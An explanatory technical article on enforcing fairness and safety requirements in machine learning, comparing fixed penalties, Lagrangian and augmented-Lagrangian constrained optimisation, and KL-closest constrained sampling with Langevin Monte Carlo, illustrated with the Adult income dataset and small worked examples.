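# Enforcing safety and fairness constraints in machine learning by sampling or by optimisation

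## Requirements, penalties and probability distributions: the basic ideas

A machine-learning model is a formula with adjustable numbers called parameters. Training means choosing those numbers so that the model's predictions fit a set of examples. Often the model must also meet other requirements. A bank may need its lending model to approve men and women at similar rates, and the operator of a chatbot may need to keep dangerous answers rare. Engineers have three broad ways to pursue such a requirement. They can add a penalty for violations to the quantity that training minimises. They can solve an optimisation problem in which the requirement is a condition on the solution. Or they can draw models, or a model's outputs, at random from a probability distribution adjusted to meet the requirement. The organisers of a workshop on constrained optimisation at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS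 (2025) say that stating the requirement explicitly has a practical benefit, because anyone can then check whether the model meets it.

### The running case: who earns over $50,000

Much of the research on fairness in machine learning uses the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Adult* dataset (1996). Each of its 48,842 rows describes one person in US census data from 1994 by 14 features, such as age, education and occupation. The task is to predict whether the person earns more than $50,000 a year. Gender is usually the protected attribute, meaning that the predictions should not disadvantage anyone because of it. Chamon, Karimi and Korba (2024), in *Constrained Sampling with Primal-Dual Langevin Monte Carlo*, report that 30.6% of the men and 10.9% of the women in the test data actually earn more than $50,000.

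Deleting the gender column does not solve the problem, because other features often encode the protected attribute (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016, *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*). In the Adult dataset, for example, the "relationship" column includes the values "Wife" and "Husband".

The Adult dataset has a known weakness in its income threshold of $50,000. Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021), in *Retiring Adult*, found that this was the 76th percentile of US income in 1994, and the 89th among women. A model that answers "no" for every woman is therefore right about nine times in ten, so high accuracy on women is weak evidence that a model is good. When they retrained with other thresholds, equalising the rates of positive predictions reduced accuracy significantly more near $25,000 than near $50,000, so results on Adult probably understate how much accuracy is often lost by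 imposing fairness. Ding and colleagues published larger census datasets as replacements, which Kliachkin, Lepšová and colleagues (2025) used to compare training methods in *Benchmarking Stochastic Approximation Algorithms for Fairness-Constrained Training of Deep Neural Networks*. But Adult is still the dataset that the optimisation and sampling literatures have in common. *Probably Approximately Correct Constrained Learning* (2020), for example, uses it to train a classifier by optimisation under the requirement that its predictions be insensitive to gender.

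### Loss, parameters and requirements

The simplest model for this task is logistic regression. It multiplies each of a person's features by a parameter, adds the results to get a score $s$, and turns the score into a probability, $p = 1/(1+e^{-s})$. A score of −1 gives a 27% probability of earning over $50,000.

The training loss measures how badly the predictions fit. Each person contributes minus the logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the true answer. If the person with the 27% prediction earns over $50,000, the contribution is $-\ln 0.27 \approx 1.31$. If not, it is $-\ln 0.73 \approx 0.31$. Training adjusts the parameters, written together as $\theta$, to minimise the total. Chamon and colleagues convert the Adult columns into 62 numbers per person and sum over 32,561 people.

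A requirement is a condition that the model must meet at a stated level. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, write the general problem (here with $\theta$ for the parameters) as

$$\min_\theta f(\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad g(\theta) \le \epsilon .$$

Here $f$ is the training loss, $g$ is the quantity to be limited, and $\epsilon$ is the constraint level, in the same units as $g$. If $g$ is the gap between men's and women's rates of positive predictions, $\epsilon$ might be 5 percentage points. A model with a gap of 4 points is then feasible, and one with a gap of 6 is not, however accurate it is.

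### Three measures of fairness

Researchers measure that gap in several ways, and the choice matters. Suppose a model flags people whom it expects to earn over $50,000, with these results in an invented population:

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| People | 100 | 100 |
| Earn over $50,000 | 30 | 10 |
| High earners the model flags | 21 | 5 |
| Lower earners the model flags | 7 | 9 |
| Everyone the model flags | 28 | 14 |

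Demographic parity (or statistical parity) requires equal rates of positive predictions in both groups. Here the rates are 28% for men and 14% for women, a gap of 14 points. The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's "four-fifths rule", which *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (2018) quotes, is looser. It requires each group's selection rate to be at least 80% of the highest group's rate. The women's rate is 50% of the men's, so the model fails this rule too.

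Equalised odds requires men and women to have the same true positive rate, the share of people earning over $50,000 whom the model flags, and the same false positive rate, the share of lower earners it flags by mistake. The false positive rate is 10% for both groups, but the true positive rate is 70% for men (21 out of 30) and 50% for women (5 out of 10). The true positive rates differ by 20 percentage points, so the model fails. A model that flagged 7 of the 10 high-earning women and was otherwise the same would meet equalised odds, but it would still flag 28 men and only 16 women. Hardt and colleagues also define a weaker condition, equal opportunity, which requires only the true positive rates to match.

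They proposed these measures because of two objections to demographic parity. First, a lender can satisfy parity by choosing carefully in one group and carelessly in the other, as long as the percentages match. Second, parity rules out even a perfect predictor when the groups really differ, as in the table, where perfect predictions would flag 30 men and 10 women. The disagreement over parity is largely about whether to trust the labels in the training data. Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2015) argue in *Fairness Constraints* that if past discrimination has distorted those labels, agreement with them is a poor standard, which makes equal proportions attractive.

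The third measure is the covariance between the prediction and the protected attribute, which is the average of their product minus the product of their averages. If men are coded as 1 and women as 0, and a flag as 1 and no flag as 0, the average product in the table is 28/200 = 0.14 and the product of the averages is 0.5 × 0.21 = 0.105, so the covariance is 0.035. Liu, Tong and Liu limit the square of the covariance in *Sampling with Trustworthy Constraints* (2021), and they tried levels from 0.0001 to 0.01 on the Adult dataset. These levels are easy to misread because they are much smaller than the gaps in rates they permit. In a population that is half men, the covariance is a quarter of the gap, so a level of 0.0001 permits a gap of 4 percentage points and a level of 0.01 permits 40.

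Zafar and colleagues use a variant that replaces the prediction with the signed distance from the classifier's decision boundary. This makes the optimisation problem convex, so an algorithm can find the best solution efficiently, which is hard with the 80% rule itself. But the covariance is a proxy for the rule and can be zero even when acceptance rates differ. For example, if three men have distances 1, 1 and −2 and three women have 2, −1 and −1, both groups average zero and so the covariance is zero, yet the model accepts two of the men and one of the women. In experiments, Zafar and colleagues observed that lower covariance went with more equal rates, but they did not derive an exact relation.

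Most sampling papers also average the predicted probabilities where the table counts yes-or-no flags. Chamon and colleagues require each gender's average probability to be no more than a tolerance $\delta$ below that of the whole population, with $\delta$ at one percentage point. If the table's percentages were average probabilities, the overall figure would be 21%, so men would pass and women would need at least 20%. *Fast Non-Log-Concave Sampling under Nonconvex Equality and Inequality Constraints with Landing* (2025) has two equations that set the gaps in average probability to exactly zero, one among true positives and negatives each. (The paper's label for the pair is demographic parity, but in the usual vocabulary it is equalised odds.)

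### Safety in the same form

Safety requirements fit the same template. For example, a model might have to recommend a drug dose between 20 and 40 milligrams. Liu and colleagues measure how far each prediction lies outside the permitted interval, so a recommendation of 43 scores 3 and one of 35 scores 0. They require the average score to be at most zero.

If each unsafe chatbot answer scores 1 and each safe answer scores 0, the average score is the rate of unsafe answers. A constraint level of 0.001 then allows at most ten unsafe answers in 10,000. A person or an automatic classifier has to decide which answers count as unsafe, and the constraint is only as good as those decisions.

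### One best model or many plausible ones

Ordinary training returns a single setting of the parameters, whereas Bayesian inference gives a probability to every setting. It starts from a prior, a distribution that expresses which parameters are plausible before seeing the data. It then multiplies the prior by the likelihood, the probability of the observed data under each setting, and rescales the result so that the probabilities sum to one, which gives the posterior.

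Suppose there are only two candidate models, A and B, which are equally probable before we see the data, and the data are three times as probable under A. The posterior probability is then 75% for A and 25% for B. An optimiser that looks for the most probable model returns A, while a sampler returns A in about three draws out of four and B in the rest, so its draws reflect the remaining uncertainty about which model is right.

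For Adult, Chamon and colleagues give each parameter a bell-shaped (Gaussian) prior centred on zero with variance 3. The posterior $\pi$ then has the form

$$\pi(\theta) = \frac{e^{-f(\theta)}}{Z}, \qquad f(\theta) = \text{training loss} + \sum_i \frac{\theta_i^2}{2 \cdot 3},$$

where $Z$ is the constant that makes the total probability one. So the training loss reappears inside the posterior, and parameters that fit well get more probability. With a neural network in place of logistic regression the idea is the same: *Learning Rate Free Sampling in Constrained Domains* (2023) describes an Adult experiment with 50 "particles", each a complete set of network weights.

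A requirement changes which distribution one wants to draw from. Suppose model A has a fairness gap of 10 points, model B has a gap of 2, and the average gap must be at most 6. The posterior's average gap is 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 2 = 8, which exceeds the limit. Many distributions would meet the limit, including one that always picks B. One looks for the feasible distribution closest to the posterior, to keep as much as possible of what the data showed.

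The usual measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a new distribution $\mu$ and a reference distribution $\pi$ over a list of possibilities, it is

$$\mathrm{KL}(\mu\,\|\,\pi) = \sum_\theta \mu(\theta)\,\ln\frac{\mu(\theta)}{\pi(\theta)},$$

with an integral in place of the sum when $\theta$ varies continuously. It is zero only when the two distributions are equal. In the example the closest feasible choice is an even split between A and B, which brings the average gap to exactly 6. Its divergence from the posterior is $0.5\ln(0.5/0.75) + 0.5\ln(0.5/0.25) \approx 0.14$. Always picking B would cost $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$. The order of the two distributions matters: swapping them in the first calculation gives about 0.13. And half of the draws from the even split are still model A, with its gap of 10 points, because this requirement limits only the average.

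### Drawing from a posterior: one Langevin step

With two models, sampling is a weighted coin toss. With 62 continuous parameters nobody can list the possibilities, and computing $Z$ is impractical. Langevin Monte Carlo avoids both problems. It starts from some setting of the parameters and repeats one small move:

$$\theta_{k+1} = \theta_k - \gamma\,\nabla f(\theta_k) + \sqrt{2\gamma}\,\beta_k .$$

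The gradient $\nabla f(\theta_k)$ is the direction in which $f$ rises fastest, so subtracting a small multiple $\gamma$ of it moves the parameters towards a better fit. The last term adds random noise, where $\beta_k$ is a fresh draw from a standard Gaussian for each parameter. This noise keeps the parameters moving, and they spend most of their time where the posterior probability is high. Without it, the update would be ordinary gradient descent, which settles at one model. The constant $Z$ does not appear in the update because it has no effect on the gradient.

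For a single parameter with $f(\theta) = \theta^2/2$, the target is a Gaussian with variance 1. At $\theta = 2$ with $\gamma = 0.01$, the gradient term moves the parameter by −0.02, while the noise typically moves it by about 0.14 in either direction. A single step is therefore mostly noise, but over thousands of steps the noise averages out and the pull towards the centre shapes the distribution. The finite step size leaves a small error, so the long-run variance in this example is about 1.005 instead of 1. Early steps also depend on where the chain began. Chamon and colleagues used 20,000 steps with $\gamma = 0.0001$ in their unconstrained run on Adult and kept the last 10,000 settings as their sample.

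### Distributions over parameters and over outputs

In this literature, "sampling" can mean drawing a model or drawing a model's output. In the Adult example, each draw is a whole classifier with its own parameters and predictions. A constraint on this distribution limits a property of the classifiers one might deploy, such as their average fairness gap. When a chatbot writes a reply, its parameters usually stay fixed and the draw is the reply. A constraint on the distribution of replies limits what users see, such as the share of unsafe replies from one deployed model.

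The notation makes it easy to confuse a distribution over models with a distribution over outputs. Liu and colleagues use $\theta$ for the weights of a neural network in their fairness experiment, and for an entire image in another experiment, where they required generated pictures to have a black square in the middle. The same algorithm worked for both because a Langevin step needs only a gradient, whatever the coordinates represent. But the consequences of a violation differ, because an unfair draw from a posterior over weights is a classifier that could mistreat every woman who applies, whereas an unsafe draw from a chatbot is one bad answer.

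In either setting, an engineer must decide how to write down the requirement so that it captures what people need, and how to make the model or the distribution meet it.

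## Writing a requirement as a constraint instead of a penalty

The usual way to impose a requirement in deep learning is to add it to the training loss with a weight chosen in advance. In the notation above, training then minimises

$$f(\theta) + c\,g(\theta)$$

for some fixed weight $c \ge 0$. This is a fixed penalty. The constraint level $\epsilon$ appears nowhere in it, and replacing $g$ with $g - \epsilon$ would change nothing, because the extra term $c\epsilon$ is a constant. If $g$ is the gap between men's and women's approval rates, the developer picks $c$, trains the model and then finds out how large the gap is.

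That notation comes from the position paper *Adopt Constraints Over Fixed Penalties in Deep Learning* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025), which argues that a fixed penalty is often the wrong default when a requirement is non-negotiable. First, in some problems no penalty weight leads to the right model. Second, where a suitable weight exists, finding it can take many training runs. Third, a model can be checked against a stated level but not against a weight. The paper presents these as known but scattered observations that it combines into one argument. Each reason faces its own objections, and a reader can accept one without the others.

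### Why a fixed weight can miss the answer

Their main example has a single parameter $x$ between 0 and $\pi/2$:

$$\min_{x} \cos x \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sin x \le \epsilon, \qquad 0 < \epsilon < 1 .$$

Over this range the cosine falls and the sine rises as $x$ increases, so the best choice is the largest $x$ the constraint allows, which is $x^* = \arcsin \epsilon$. For $\epsilon = 0.5$, $x^* = \pi/6 \approx 0.524$ and the loss is 0.866.

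With a fixed penalty, one minimises $\cos x + c \sin x$ instead. The second derivative, $-\cos x - c\sin x$, is negative everywhere below $\pi/2$, so the minimum is always at an endpoint. The value is 1 at $x = 0$ and $c$ at $x = \pi/2$. If $c < 1$, the minimum is at $\pi/2$, where $\sin x = 1$ and the constraint has had no effect. If $c > 1$, the minimum is at 0, where $\sin x = 0$, which is much stricter than the requirement and gives the worst possible loss. The two endpoints tie at $c = 1$, so no weight gives $\arcsin\epsilon$.

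Using the Lagrange multiplier as the penalty weight also fails. The multiplier is the weight at which the gradients of the loss and the penalty cancel at the constrained solution $x^*$. Here that means $-\sin x^* + \lambda^* \cos x^* = 0$, so $\lambda^* = \epsilon/\sqrt{1-\epsilon^2}$, or about 0.577 when $\epsilon = 0.5$. With this weight, the penalised objective has its maximum over the whole range at $x^* \approx 0.524$, where it is 1.155, compared with 1 at $x=0$ and 0.577 at $x = \pi/2$. Gradient descent therefore moves away from $x^*$, ending at 0 if it starts slightly to the left and at $\pi/2$ if it starts slightly to the right.

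The example comes from a blog post by Degrave and Korshunova (2021), *Why are machine learning algorithms hard to tune?*, which explains the general pattern with a plot. Each achievable model is a point, with the loss on one axis and the constrained quantity on the other. The best trade-offs form a curve called the Pareto front, where improving one quantity worsens the other. Points with the same weighted sum of the two quantities lie on a straight line whose slope depends on the weight. Minimising the sum means sliding this line as far towards the origin as it can go while still touching the curve. If the curve bows towards the origin, changing the slope moves the point of last contact along the curve, so each trade-off can be reached with some weight. If the curve bulges away from the origin, as the quarter circle traced by $(\cos x, \sin x)$ does, the last contact is always at one end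 of the curve.

The same thing can happen with a handful of candidate models. Suppose a lender can choose among three, with these invented figures:

| | Error rate (%) | Approval gap (points) | Error + 0.5 × gap | Error + 1 × gap | Error + 1.5 × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 10 | 10 | 15 | 20 | 25 |
| Model B | 16 | 5 | 18.5 | 21 | 23.5 |
| Model C | 20 | 0 | 20 | 20 | 20 |

If the gap may be at most 5 points, B is the best model. But A beats B for every weight below 1.2 and C beats B for every weight above 0.8, so B is not the best choice at any weight. (Choosing between A and C at random can also give a gap of 5 points, but only on average.) *Double Fairness Policy Learning* (2026) has a similar example with three decision rules, all of them efficient trade-offs. Using a weighted sum finds two of them but not the one with the highest value.

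*The Fairness-Accuracy Pareto Front* (2020) says that the curve between fairness and accuracy may well bend the wrong way for neural networks. *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning* (2023) proves that even two-layer linear networks, which are among the simplest, can have efficient trade-offs that no fixed weights reach. Neither result shows how much a developer typically loses by using fixed weights. The loss is also hard to check in a given case because, as Ramirez and colleagues point out, one would have to know the curve near the constraint level, which means solving the constrained problem first. This reason for using a constraint therefore rests on a risk whose frequency is unknown.

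It also disappears when the problem is convex. Take the loss $(1-x)^2$ with the requirement $x^2 \le 0.25$. The penalised objective $(1-x)^2 + cx^2$ has its minimum at $x = 1/(1+c)$, so $c = 1$ gives the constrained answer of 0.5, and other weights give every other positive value up to 1. Ramirez and colleagues prove more generally that, in a convex problem, the constrained solution is a minimiser of the weighted sum when the Lagrange multipliers are used as fixed weights. *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?* (2022) adds that in convex problems no algorithm can outperform training to convergence with properly chosen weights. Some fairness problems are convex, such as logistic regression under the covariance constraint of Zafar and colleagues. But the developer still has to find the weight. Tightening the requirement in the example to $x^2 \le 0.1$ moves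 the correct weight from 1 to about 2.16, and in a realistic problem there is no formula for it.

### Letting training adjust the weight

The alternative that Ramirez and colleagues use as their illustration keeps the weighted sum but treats the weight as a variable. It starts from the Lagrangian,

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta, \lambda) = f(\theta) + \lambda\,\big(g(\theta) - \epsilon\big), \qquad \lambda \ge 0,$$

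and looks for the model that minimises the largest value $\mathcal{L}$ can take over all $\lambda$. If a model violates the constraint, that largest value is infinite, because $\lambda$ can grow without limit. If a model is feasible, the largest value is just $f(\theta)$. The problem is therefore the original constrained one in another form.

A simple algorithm alternates two steps:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \eta_\lambda\,(g(\theta) - \epsilon)\big), \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta_\theta\,\big(\nabla f(\theta) + \lambda \nabla g(\theta)\big).$$

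The multiplier rises in proportion to the violation and falls when the measured value is below the limit. With a limit of 5 percentage points and a multiplier step size $\eta_\lambda$ of 0.1, a gap of 12 points raises the multiplier by 0.7, and a later gap of 3 points lowers it by 0.2. The algorithm then takes an ordinary gradient step on the model's parameters, using the current multiplier as the penalty weight. A fixed penalty is the special case $\eta_\lambda = 0$. Such algorithms are called primal-dual methods, after the model's parameters (the primal variables) and the multipliers (the dual variables).

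However, these plain updates also fail in the cosine example. While $x$ is below $\arcsin\epsilon$, the multiplier stays at zero and $x$ climbs. Once $x$ passes the limit, the multiplier grows, but $x$ keeps climbing until the multiplier exceeds $\tan x$. The constraint is still violated as $x$ comes back, so the multiplier keeps growing and pushes $x$ too far the other way. In a follow-up post, Degrave and Korshunova compare the multiplier to the stored energy of an oscillating system. Ramirez and colleagues found that, depending on $\epsilon$, the plain updates either oscillated around the solution or got stuck at an end of the range. At $\pi/2$, for instance, the gradient of the sine is zero, so no multiplier can move $x$ back.

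The remedy is damping. The model's gradient step uses the weight

$$\lambda + k\,\big(g(\theta) - \epsilon\big)$$

in place of $\lambda$ alone. Since $\lambda$ is a running total of past violations and the added term responds to the present one, engineers call this a proportional-integral (PI) controller, the design behind many industrial regulators. *On PI Controllers for Updating Lagrange Multipliers in Constrained Optimization* (2024) develops the analogy: the multiplier is the control knob, the violation is the error signal, and the training step is a black box that responds to the knob. When the violation is shrinking, the added term shrinks too, so the push eases off before $x$ reaches the limit. With a damping coefficient $k$ of 12 and 1,000 iterations, Ramirez and colleagues recovered $\arcsin\epsilon$ at every constraint level they tried, and the multiplier settled at $\lambda^*$.

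The arch example shows why. Near the solution, damping has the same effect on $x$ as adding $\tfrac{k}{2}(\sin x - \epsilon)^2$ to the Lagrangian. Without this term, the Lagrangian's second derivative at $x^*$ is $-1/\cos x^*$, so $x^*$ is a local maximum. The term adds $k\cos^2 x^*$ to the second derivative, which makes $x^*$ a local minimum once $k$ exceeds $1/\cos^3 x^*$. This threshold is about 1.5 for $\epsilon = 0.5$ and 4.6 for $\epsilon = 0.8$, both well below 12.

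A Lagrangian with such a squared term is an augmented Lagrangian, a tool used in optimisation since 1969. Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Dual Optimistic Ascent (PI Control) is the Augmented Lagrangian Method in Disguise*, proved that the two methods generate the same sequence of models for equality constraints and converge to the same set of solutions for inequality constraints. The proof assumes one gradient step per multiplier update. When training takes several steps between updates, they recommend the explicit augmented Lagrangian. They also show that a large damping coefficient reduces oscillation but can leave the problem badly scaled, which slows convergence.

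Ramirez and colleagues object only to penalties that are a fixed multiple of $g$, and they explicitly exempt classical penalty methods. These methods add a term that penalises the violation itself, for example $\tfrac{k}{2}\max(0, \sin x - 0.5)^2$, which is zero for every feasible $x$. In the cosine example, this term gives $\sin x \approx 0.556$ with $k = 12$ and $0.506$ with $k = 100$, and a large enough $k$ brings $\sin x$ as close to 0.5 as one likes. This works because the penalty includes the level 0.5. The example also shows that writing down the constraint is not enough, because the simplest constrained algorithm failed on it, as the fixed multiple of $g$ did.

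### What it costs to find a weight

The second reason applies even where a good weight exists. Ramirez and colleagues illustrate it by repeating an experiment on sparsity, which means switching off parts of a network to make it smaller and cheaper to run. They trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, with the requirement that at most 50% of its weights remain active. They began with two extreme penalty weights and repeatedly tried a value between the closest ones on either side (bisection), stopping when the active share came within one percentage point of 50%. It took seven complete training runs:

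| Run | Penalty weight | Active share (%) | Training accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 84.5 | 99.97 |
| 2 | 1 | 25.3 | 99.97 |
| 3 | 0.0316 | 68.1 | 99.96 |
| 4 | 0.178 | 54.2 | 100.00 |
| 5 | 0.422 | 39.0 | 100.00 |
| 6 | 0.274 | 46.9 | 99.99 |
| 7 | 0.221 | 50.5 | 99.99 |

The number of runs, seven, depends on the stopping rule. A developer who only needed the active share to be below 50% could have stopped after the second run. Ramirez and colleagues write that this sparser model performed worse as a result, but its training accuracy matched that of the densest model to two decimal places. The task is probably too easy to show how overshooting hurts performance. It does show that a developer could not tell from a weight of 0.221 that the active share would be 50%.

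Evidence from larger networks is stronger. In *Controlled Sparsity via Constrained Optimization*, Gallego-Posada, Ramirez and colleagues (2022) trained the image classifier ResNet18 with a range of penalty weights. The active share stayed above 80% while the weight grew by several orders of magnitude, then dropped abruptly below 40%. When they replaced the penalty with a constraint, the networks consistently reached the target share, each in a single run. It was also easy to set separate levels for different parts of the network, because each level is a percentage. However, violations early in training accumulated in the multiplier, which kept increasing the sparsity after the network had met its target. They fixed this by resetting the multiplier to zero as soon as the constraint held.

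The second experiment of Ramirez and colleagues compares a fixed penalty with a constraint. They generated 400 points in two equal classes and fitted a linear classifier, requiring the average predicted probability of class 0 to be at least 70%. Only half of the points belong to that class, so any method that meets the requirement loses some accuracy. They tested 20 values between 0 and 100, using each once as a fixed penalty weight and once as the step size for the multiplier.

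None of the 20 penalty weights hit the 70% target. Up to a weight of 1, the average probability stayed below 55%. At 2.15 it jumped to 75%, with an accuracy of 74%, and from 4.6 upwards accuracy fell to about 50%, no better than guessing. The Lagrangian method reached 70%, with an accuracy of 84.25%, for 15 of the 20 step sizes, from 0.00215 to 100. It missed the target with a step size of zero, which never updates the multiplier, and with the four smallest nonzero step sizes, for which the multiplier was evidently still rising when training ended.

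This is good evidence that a step size is easier to choose than a weight, at least in a toy problem, but it does not show that a fixed weight cannot work here. In the successful runs the multiplier settled at about 1.83, between the neighbouring grid values 1 and 2.15. Once the multiplier stops moving, the Lagrangian update is identical to training with a fixed weight of 1.83, so a finer search would very likely have found a weight that meets the target. The Lagrangian method found one without a search over weights.

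Research on multi-task learning, in which one network learns several tasks at once, suggests that tuning may be less of a burden than this. Ramirez and colleagues say that weights rarely transfer between problems, but *Scalarization for Multi-Task and Multi-Domain Learning at Scale* (2023) found that the best weights stayed fairly consistent as networks became deeper or wider. A developer could therefore tune on a small network and reuse the weights on a large one, as long as the tasks stay the same. *Uniform Loss vs. Specialized Optimization* (2025) retrained with fixed weights taken from adaptive methods. The results were competitive but sometimes unstable, and getting the weights required running the adaptive method first. Yang, Ikemura and colleagues (2025), in *AutoScale*, report that well-chosen fixed weights can match or beat far more complex methods, but that it remains unclear how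 to find them without an exhaustive search. These papers support the view, which Ramirez and colleagues accept, that a fixed penalty is often an adequate baseline. All three study performance across tasks without setting a threshold that a model must meet, so they offer little evidence about reaching a required level.

The extra computation for a constrained run seems small. In timings from an earlier version of the position paper, it was 5.2% in the 70% task and 1.6% in the sparsity task. Updating the multiplier takes no extra gradient computation, because it uses only the value of the constraint, which training has to compute anyway. The larger burden is on the developer, who has to implement the updates and may have to choose a damping coefficient as well as a step size.

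### What a stated level adds, and where it comes from

The third reason is accountability. Suppose a company requires its classifier to have no fairness gap, but trains it with a penalty. If an engineer lowers the penalty's weight to gain accuracy, the gap grows, but the change looks like routine tuning. With a constraint, the engineer would have to change $\epsilon$ from 0 to, for example, 3 percentage points, which anyone reading the specification could see. Ramirez and colleagues make the same point about a language model that must produce no unsafe responses. Training with a penalty may yield a model that gives a few unsafe responses in return for slightly more helpful answers, and this trade-off isn't visible in the formulation. Kliachkin and colleagues cite a similar argument by Cotter and colleagues, who found a weighted sum opaque because nobody can tell from the weights how the model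 balances the objectives.

But a company can publish a level without training with a constraint. It could announce a limit of 5 points, train with a penalty, measure the gap and discard every model that exceeds the limit. An auditor would have just as much to check. Ramirez and colleagues acknowledge that one can still measure the level a penalised model reaches, but they object that the penalty formulation provides no required level to compare it with. The accountability argument is therefore a strong reason to state levels, but a weaker reason to choose any particular way of training.

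Writing a requirement as a constraint also assumes that somebody can choose the level. Sometimes the number comes from outside, as with the memory of a phone or the four-fifths rule for selection rates, but in other cases there is no natural threshold. Ramirez and colleagues name regularisers (terms that discourage needlessly complicated models), soft preferences and proxy measures as cases where a penalty may suit the problem better, because a hard limit would draw a sharper line than the problem warrants. A level in unclear units, such as those of a squared covariance, is also easy to misread. And if a developer tries several levels and keeps the one with the best results, they are still using trial and error, but on the level instead of the weight. Chamon, Paternain and colleagues (2020), in *The Empirical Duality Gap of Constrained Statistical Learning*, concede that the difficulty of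 finding weights matters less when weights and levels are both chosen from the data, although they still consider levels easier to interpret.

If the required level is impossible to meet, the violation never reaches zero and the plain update raises the multiplier indefinitely. From this the developer can at least tell that the model cannot meet the requirement, whereas training with a fixed penalty would return a model with no sign of the problem.

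Ramirez and colleagues list two further counterarguments that apply even to genuine requirements. The first is that constrained problems with neural networks are hard to solve. Kliachkin and colleagues note that no existing algorithm has guarantees for the general case, in which the loss and the constraints are both non-convex, non-smooth and estimated from random batches of data. The second is that a model can satisfy a constraint on its training data and violate it on new data. Ramirez and colleagues answer that the difficulty is a reason to develop better methods, and that penalties generalise no better. The second answer is fair, but it doesn't give constraints an advantage on new data.

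Ramirez and colleagues advise developers to decide first whether the quantity is a requirement or a preference, and to use a penalty for a preference. For a requirement, they advise looking for a model structure that makes violations impossible. For example, a model that must recommend a dose between 20 and 40 milligrams can compute $20 + 20/(1+e^{-s})$ from its raw score $s$. The result always lies in that range, so the model needs no penalty weight or multiplier. Fairness gaps and rates of unsafe answers depend on the data and rarely allow such a construction. For these quantities in large networks, Ramirez and colleagues suggest starting with a primal-dual method and moving to an augmented Lagrangian if the multipliers oscillate.

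## Requirements that hold on average and requirements that hold in every draw

A training run returns one model, which either meets a requirement or doesn't. A posterior or a chatbot can produce many draws, so a requirement on it can mean two things. An average constraint limits an expected value, such as the mean fairness gap over the models one might draw, so single draws may exceed the limit. A per-draw constraint applies to every model or output that the distribution can produce. The choice between them determines which distribution to sample from and affects how much of the case against fixed penalties still holds.

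### The closest distribution that meets an average limit

Let $\pi$ be the reference distribution, $g$ the quantity to limit and $\epsilon$ the constraint level. Chamon and colleagues and Liu and colleagues both look for the distribution $\mu$ that solves

$$\min_\mu \mathrm{KL}(\mu\,\|\,\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_\mu[g(\theta)] \le \epsilon ,$$

where $\mathbb{E}_\mu$ is the average over draws from $\mu$. The opening section solved a small case by inspection. The posterior gave 75% to model A, with a gap of 10 points, and 25% to model B, with a gap of 2. An even split was the closest distribution with an average gap of at most 6.

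The general solution comes from the Lagrangian, which here is

$$L(\mu,\lambda) = \mathrm{KL}(\mu\,\|\,\pi) + \lambda\,\big(\mathbb{E}_\mu[g] - \epsilon\big), \qquad \lambda \ge 0 .$$

The divergence and the expected value are both averages over $\mu$, so they combine into a single logarithm:

$$L(\mu,\lambda) = \sum_\theta \mu(\theta)\,\ln\frac{\mu(\theta)}{\pi(\theta)\,e^{-\lambda g(\theta)}} \;-\; \lambda\epsilon .$$

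The denominators do not sum to one, but dividing them by their total $Z_\lambda$ turns them into a probability distribution:

$$\mu_\lambda(\theta) = \frac{\pi(\theta)\,e^{-\lambda g(\theta)}}{Z_\lambda}, \qquad L(\mu,\lambda) = \mathrm{KL}(\mu\,\|\,\mu_\lambda) - \ln Z_\lambda - \lambda\epsilon .$$

Only the divergence from $\mu_\lambda$ now depends on $\mu$, and it reaches its minimum of zero when $\mu = \mu_\lambda$. This tilted distribution $\mu_\lambda$ is the reference reweighted to make draws with a large $g$ less likely. In the example, an even split needs $0.75\,e^{-10\lambda} = 0.25\,e^{-2\lambda}$, so $\lambda = (\ln 3)/8 \approx 0.137$. Each extra point of gap then lowers a model's relative probability by about 13%.

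If the reference $\pi$ is a posterior, it is proportional to $e^{-f(\theta)}$, and the tilted distribution is proportional to $e^{-(f(\theta)+\lambda g(\theta))}$. Training with a fixed penalty minimises the same weighted sum, $f(\theta)+\lambda g(\theta)$, so a developer who samples using this penalised loss instead of minimising it gets draws from the tilted distribution.

### The right multiplier and what it measures

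The smallest value of the Lagrangian is $d(\lambda) = -\ln Z_\lambda - \lambda\epsilon$. It is at most the optimum of the constrained problem, because the term $\lambda(\mathbb{E}_\mu[g]-\epsilon)$ is zero or negative for every feasible $\mu$. If the average of $g$ under the tilted distribution $\mu_\lambda$ is exactly $\epsilon$ for some $\lambda$, this term is zero and $d(\lambda)$ equals the divergence of $\mu_\lambda$ from the reference. No feasible distribution has a divergence below $d(\lambda)$, so none is closer to the reference than $\mu_\lambda$. If the reference already meets the limit, the multiplier is zero and the reference is the answer.

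Chamon and colleagues state the general result, known as strong duality. If some distribution at a finite divergence from the reference meets every inequality strictly and every equality exactly, then the highest lower bound equals the optimum and a finite multiplier attains it. In the two-model example with a limit of 6, always picking B satisfies the condition because B's gap is 2. With a limit of 2 the condition fails, because no mixture of A and B averages less than 2. The only feasible choice is then to always pick B, and no finite multiplier produces it because $e^{-\lambda g}$ never reduces A's probability to zero.

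The result holds for almost any function $g$ of the parameters. An equal mixture of two distributions has an average gap exactly midway between theirs, however irregularly the gap varies with a neural network's weights. The constraint is therefore linear in $\mu$, and the KL divergence is convex in $\mu$, so the problem is convex. This doesn't make sampling easy, though. Chamon and colleagues point out that the convexity holds along mixtures of distributions, whereas a Langevin sampler moves individual points and is helped by a different kind of convexity, which does require well-behaved $f$ and $g$.

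The multiplier is also the rate at which the smallest achievable divergence rises as the limit $\epsilon$ falls. In the example, lowering the limit from 6 points to 5.9 raises the divergence from 0.144 to 0.158. This increase of 0.014 is about 0.1 times the multiplier of 0.137.

In the Adult experiment of Chamon and colleagues, which used a tolerance of one percentage point, the multiplier was 0 for men and about 160 for women. The men's constraint therefore did not increase the divergence from the posterior. Tightening the women's tolerance by another percentage point would increase that divergence by at least 160 × 0.01 = 1.6, though this does not translate directly into lost accuracy.

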